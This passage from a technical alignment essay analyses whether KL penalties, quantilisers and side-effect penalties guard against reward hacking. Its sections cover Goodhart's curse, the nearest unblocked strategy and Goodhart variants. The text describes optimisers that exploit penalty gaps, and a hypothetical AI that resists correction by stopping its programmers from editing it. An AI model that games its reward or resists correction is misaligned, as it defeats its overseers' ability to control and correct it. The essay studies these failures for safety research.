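Such differences matter more for long responses. Suppose the mismatch, KL(q‖π), is 0.001 nats per token. Over 32,768 tokens, the maximum length in the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, it lowers the measured KL by 33 nats. If the reward included the uncorrected estimate, this would raise the reward by 0.03 at λ = 0.001. At the PPO trainer's default of λ = 0.05, it would raise the reward by 1.6, more than the reward for a correct answer.

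## Which alignment arguments rely on which claim

Arguments about AI safety often contain a premise about penalties, for example that a KL penalty keeps a model safe, or that a capable model will get around any penalty. We can test which of the two claims such an argument depends on by replacing this premise with the other claim and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, evidence for the other claim doesn't support the argument. Some arguments need no premise about penalties, so they depend on neither claim.

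### Does a KL penalty protect against a wrong reward?

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, apply the duality theorem to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that the reward model's errors determine which response is picked. They cite an experiment with 25% noise in the preference labels, in which performance got worse once N passed 16.

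One proposed way to mitigate reward hacking, where a policy gets a high proxy reward without achieving the intended result, is to add a KL penalty and draw the response from the best penalised policy. The argument is that this policy maximises the worst-case reward over a set of reward errors. This relies on the robustness claim. The exploitation claim can't replace it, because the fact that optimisers find gaps in penalties is no reason to expect a penalty to make up for a bad reward model.

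The argument also holds only if the real reward error lies in the robust set, as Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge. This condition is the argument's weak point, because a nonzero error that averages zero under the reference policy is never in that set. For such an error, the argument must rely on the weaker guarantee with an error term, and that guarantee may be too low to be useful.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to an older version of the method, which returns the single response with the highest penalised score. In the chatbot example, that version always answers plainly at λ = 1 and always uses emojis at λ = 0.25, so it never divides its choices between the two in the way the hedge requires. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a much simpler penalty based on sentence length, which performed as well as or better than earlier methods. Good results from a penalised method are therefore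 weak evidence that hedging against a worst case produced them.

A more common argument for the KL penalty, made in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that the penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data. This argument holds only if the reward model is more accurate near those data and the reference policy produces similar text. The duality theorem establishes neither condition, since its robust set would be the same if the reward model had been trained on unrelated text.

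If the argument is right, the penalty should be most valuable when the reward model is poor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives some evidence on this by testing an alternative that penalises large training gradients instead of distance from a reference policy. In repeated runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the alternative did significantly better than a KL penalty when the reward model was weak, though the KL penalty may still have helped.

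### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser limits optimisation in another way. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a compromise between imitating people and maximising expected utility. The designers choose a base distribution, such as possible actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. A 0.1-quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10% of the distribution.

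Suppose the base distribution gives 100 plans equal probability. The plan with the highest score causes 1,000 units of hidden harm, and the others cause none. Picking a plan at random causes an expected harm of 10 units. A 0.1-quantiliser picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans, so its expected harm is 100 units, while a maximiser always causes 1,000.

A 0.1-quantiliser's expected cost is guaranteed to be at most ten times that of the base distribution, because the quantiliser never makes an action more than ten times as likely as the base distribution does. This holds for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility.

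The quantiliser argument needs a worst case over unknown costs, which the exploitation claim can't provide. This worst case is close to the one in the duality theorem. An adversary can assign any costs to actions as long as their average under the base distribution is k. It does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, which makes the agent's expected loss k times that factor. This loss is a convex penalty subtracted from the expected utility, so the quantiliser is the robustness claim applied to a different penalty.

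The difference between the penalties matters for rare actions. A quantiliser limits how much more likely any action can become. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare action becomes far more likely. A 0.1-quantiliser has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from its base distribution. The table compares it with a policy restricted only by the same KL divergence.

| Probability under the base distribution | Highest probability under a 0.1-quantiliser | Highest probability with a KL limit of 2.30 nats |
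|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 64% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 9.5% |

A quantiliser therefore limits the average error even when errors are heavy-tailed and a KL penalty fails. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the average error was 2, a 0.1-quantiliser's average error is at most 20, whereas a policy with almost no KL divergence can have an arbitrarily large average error.

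The guarantee depends on the base distribution having a low expected cost. The 2019 LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the distribution comes from a human teacher. A teacher may forget to mention some failures in the reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. According to the post, nobody can guarantee good performance without an assumption of this kind.

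MIRI notes that the assumption can fail because ordinary actions may tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Ten times the cost of ordinary behaviour could then be very large.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes ten decisions with a separate 0.1-quantiliser for each, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^10 times as likely. The tenfold limit still holds when individual decisions cause harms that add up, but not when only a combination of decisions can cause the harm.

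A gap in the base distribution causes the same problem as a gap in a KL penalty. Suppose, as before, that people take a harmful action once in a billion opportunities, but an imitation of them gives it a probability of 1%. If the action has the highest score, a 0.01-quantiliser based on the imitation takes it every time, while one based on the people takes it at most once in ten million opportunities. Taylor's theorem holds in both cases, so an argument that a particular quantiliser is safe also needs a premise about where its base distribution came from.

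### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, sets out an argument by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If designers add a penalty to exclude a bad plan, the next-best plan may be a very similar one that narrowly avoids the penalty.

In the article's example, each penalty works until the AI can consider more options. The AI maximises human happiness, at first by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers deduct 100 points for that. It then turns to cocaine. After they penalise a list of drugs, it considers inventing a new one, then paying people to administer heroin, then running an advertising campaign for it.

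The conclusion is that a series of penalties will not make a capable AI safe. The argument needs the exploitation claim, and it has three preconditions:

- The AI searches for plans by a criterion that similar plans also meet. If one drug produces happiness, another probably will too.
- The range of options is too rich for designers to list all the alternatives. Noughts and crosses doesn't qualify, because anyone can check every square.
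- The AI has no complete specification of what people value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

The robustness claim can't replace the exploitation claim here, even though the duality theorem covers this kind of penalty. Suppose heroin scores 150, cocaine 149 and household chores 60, and a penalty of 100 lowers heroin to 50. In the equivalent game, the adversary can cut the reward for heroin by up to 100 but can't change the reward for cocaine. The penalty makes the AI robust to the designers having overrated heroin, but the AI then chooses cocaine over chores.

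The argument applies less to a KL penalty than to a list of forbidden acts, because a KL penalty discourages everything the reference policy seldom does. Such a penalty is closer to Yudkowsky's recommendation to restrict an AI to approved kinds of plan instead of excluding bad ones. The remaining danger is that the reference policy gives a harmful plan too high a probability, as in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

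In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano argued that the design looks so clearly doomed that people are unlikely to build it. On this view, the problem is a reason to reject AIs that maximise an explicitly defined goal. A reply suggested that the real disagreement may be over whether advanced AIs will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Engineers already patch rewards on a small scale, as with the earlier penalty for repeated phrases, but this doesn't show that anyone would rely on patches to control a much more capable system.

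The story's catastrophic ending depends on the exploitation claim and on two further assumptions, that the AI would resist correction and that it would have the power to do so. The last harmful plan appears when the AI has become able to stop its programmers from editing it, and a gap in a penalty explains only why the AI prefers that plan.

### The non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is that advanced AI should be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, for instance, designers should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. They should still add safeguards, just as engineers build a containment shell around a nuclear reactor that they don't expect to melt down.

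The principle implies that a plan shouldn't rely on a penalty to restrain a search for harmful actions. The main reason is the exploitation claim, since the search may find options the designers didn't consider when they wrote the penalty. If the penalty were known to have no gaps, the same plan would still waste computing power but would be much less dangerous.

Under the theorem, training with a KL penalty is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary. This equivalence creates no conflict between the AI and its operators, so the robustness claim does not imply that every KL penalty breaks the principle.

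A reward that strongly favours an action the penalty has to restrain is more likely to violate the principle. In the imitation example, the harmful action has a proxy reward of 10, and only the KL penalty discourages it. Under the principle, the designer should correct that reward before strengthening the penalty.

### Scepticism about side-effect penalties

Lindner and colleagues conclude that penalties for side effects still face serious unsolved problems. Their objections rely on different premises, but all concern the objective rather than poor training, because they consider only side effects that would remain even under the best policy for the reward.

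The objection about offsetting, in which an agent puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, relies on the exploitation claim. Substituting the robustness claim gives a true but useless result. If the penalty is 0.1 for each step that the vase is intact, the adversary can cut the reward for each of those steps by up to 0.1, so the agent is hedged against an intact vase being worth less than its designers thought.

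A second objection is that a penalty can make an agent do nothing. In a chaotic environment, even an ordinary movement may eventually change the weather. If the penalty counts every such change, every action incurs a large penalty and the agent stays still unless λ is small, in which case the penalty may no longer prevent serious harm. Better predictions make this worse, because the agent can foresee more of its actions' consequences.

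An agent that does nothing isn't exploiting the penalty, since it has found no harmful act with a low penalty. The problem is still a definition gap, because the penalty treats harmless changes in the weather as if they were a hurricane. The robustness claim describes this problem quite well, since the agent is hedging against cuts to the reward for every action, and the cuts are so large that nothing seems worth doing. Evidence that agents exploit side-effect penalties would not support the objection about inaction, and preventing offsetting would not answer it.

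### Goodhart's curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* makes an argument that needs no premise about penalties. It combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis. If someone's estimates of several options are right on average but noisy, the option with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated, and options with noisier estimates are more likely to rank highest.

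In the article's example, five actions are each worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. By a short calculation, one of these bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time.

Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful system optimising a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overestimates the true value. The system does this "neutrally", by searching for high proxy values rather than for ways to do harm. This argument does not depend on either claim about penalties.

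Penalties become relevant when people propose remedies. One remedy is mild optimisation, which stops short of finding the maximum, as a quantiliser does. The article warns that strong optimisation may find any loophole in the definition of "mild". This is the exploitation claim, which follows from Goodhart's curse when the objective is reward minus penalty and the error is in the penalty.

Another remedy is to make the AI avoid actions when it is unsure of their value, but the AI can become certain about a wrong definition of value. Suppose its designers define human values by a procedure that examines human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain and heeds people's warnings. Once it has scanned a brain in detail, it becomes certain that the procedure's answer is to feed people heroin, and it loses the uncertainty that kept it cautious. A penalty on uncertainty would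 have a definition gap here, because it measures doubt about the formal definition, while the designers care about distance from their real values.

### The four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

| Effect | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise | With independent normal errors, a policy has a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of 10 |
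| Extremal | A high proxy value occurs in unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship fails | A reward model scores text unlike its training data |
| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy without improving the goal | A robot stands in a sprinkler so that all the tomatoes appear to be watered |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals causes the link to fail | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

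The regressional, extremal and causal effects can occur without a second agent. A KL penalty may reduce the extremal effect by keeping the policy in familiar conditions, but no penalty can remove the regressional effect, because it occurs whenever the proxy is inexact.

Only the adversarial effect needs another agent with its own goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator selects cases with a high value of G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is noise that averages zero. An agent with a different goal, H, acts first and favours cases in which H multiplied by X is large. In those cases, H and X tend to have the same sign. When the regulator then selects for positive X, it unknowingly selects for high H as well.

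### Why the duality supplies no such agent

The agent in that model has a goal, knows how the regulator will choose and changes which cases the regulator sees. The adversary in the duality theorem, which Brekelmans and colleagues call "an adversary defined by the regularizer", does none of this. A formula gives its move from the policy, the reference policy and λ, and calculating that move doesn't alter the reward model, the training data or anything else in the world.

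The same policy can also have several such adversaries. In the earlier two-action example, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus produce the same policy, but their adversaries change the rewards differently. Because the adversary depends on which of two equivalent formulas an engineer wrote, it is not an opponent inside the model.

When an algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent exploits a penalty, the failure is regressional, extremal or causal. It resembles a "cobra effect" in that the designers set an incentive and an optimiser responds to it, but Manheim and Garrabrant represent that effect by adding the regulator's metric to a goal the agent already has. Such an algorithm has no earlier goal and only improves the score it is given. A partly trained model might have goals of its own, but establishing that would take separate evidence.

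### Does exploitation show that a model opposes its penalty?

A policy that exploits a penalty scores well on it. The agent that breaks the vase satisfies the penalty as written, so its behaviour is poor evidence that it aims to resist penalties.

Training can also exploit a penalty without giving the model any information about it. With the minimum-length bug described earlier, training can make the end token more likely because this lowers the KL estimate. The finished model then tends strongly to stop early, even though the penalty no longer operates.

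One way to test whether a trained model aims to defeat penalties would be to tell it about a new penalty without retraining it. A model with that aim should look for a way around the new penalty, whereas one that had merely learned to exploit an old gap should carry on as before, even if this now earned a high penalty.

The SocioHack experiments come closer to showing a model that reasons about penalties. But the model's task was to score well under written rules, and looking for loopholes served that task, so the experiments don't show that the model had its own aim of defeating rules. Conversely, a model that never exploited its penalty could still have harmful aims.

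### Is the word "adversary" useful?

A sceptic can reply that penalty exploitation is ordinary optimisation and that calling the optimiser an adversary adds nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) takes a similar view of reward hacking, describing it as decision-making under model misspecification, in which a system chooses what looks best according to a model that is wrong.

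This reply is largely right. Simple algorithms put the vase back on the belt because that plan has the highest score. We can predict this result without mentioning an adversary, and the word "adversary" encourages people to look for intentions.

The word is a useful reminder that an average error can be a poor guide to the error an optimiser will find, as with the earlier reward model that was wrong about only one output in a million. But "the optimiser selects for errors" makes the same point without suggesting an opponent.

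The best counterargument is that worst-case analysis is right for a strong optimiser whether or not anyone intends harm, because a strong enough optimiser will find any gap in the penalty that it can exploit for more reward. Taylor's guarantee for quantilisers has the same advantage, since it holds however the hidden costs arose.

A strong optimiser searches for the outcome with the highest score, which needn't be the worst outcome. When reward errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimisation can raise the true reward without limit. Planning for the worst can then give up good results for no benefit. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* discusses scoring each response by the lowest rating from several reward models, and cites evidence that this can do worse than taking the average when there are too few models or their ratings are too closely related.

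For a penalty, the useful worst case is the most harmful behaviour among those with the highest penalised scores, because training favours those behaviours. The duality theorem takes the penalty as given, so it provides no evidence that a particular penalty is free of gaps, even if worst-case analysis suits strong optimisers.

### An invented argument and its repair

The following argument is invented. It slides from one claim to the other:

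1. A KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to an adversary.
2. A sufficiently capable model will learn to beat any adversary it trains against.
3. Training with a KL penalty therefore teaches a capable model to beat its safety constraints.
4. Developers should therefore stop using KL penalties on capable models.

The first premise is true of the imagined adversary, which tampers with rewards. The second is plausible for a real opponent that makes mistakes, but the imagined adversary by definition makes the most damaging move allowed against the current policy. A better policy raises the guaranteed minimum without escaping the penalty, which is how the penalised objective is meant to work.

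The conclusion about safety constraints then replaces the imagined adversary with the penalty in the training code. That penalty may well have gaps, but the theorem is not evidence that it does. The word "teaches" also suggests that the model acquires a general aim of defeating constraints, or a general skill at doing so, which doesn't follow even if training has exploited a gap.

A sound version leaves out the duality theorem and describes a particular gap:

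1. The designers want to discourage some behaviour, but the computed penalty for it is small.
2. The behaviour's advantage in proxy reward is greater than λ times its extra penalty.
3. The training algorithm is strong enough to find the behaviour.
4. Training will therefore tend to make the behaviour common, even though the penalty was meant to discourage it.

Developers can check these premises. In the imitation example with λ = 1, always taking the harmful action gains 10 in proxy reward and incurs a penalty of only 4.6, for a net gain of 5.4. If the people were the reference policy, the penalty would be 20.7, which is more than the reward gained. The repaired argument therefore supports using a better reference policy. Dropping the KL penalty would make matters worse, because the harmful action would then gain the full 10.
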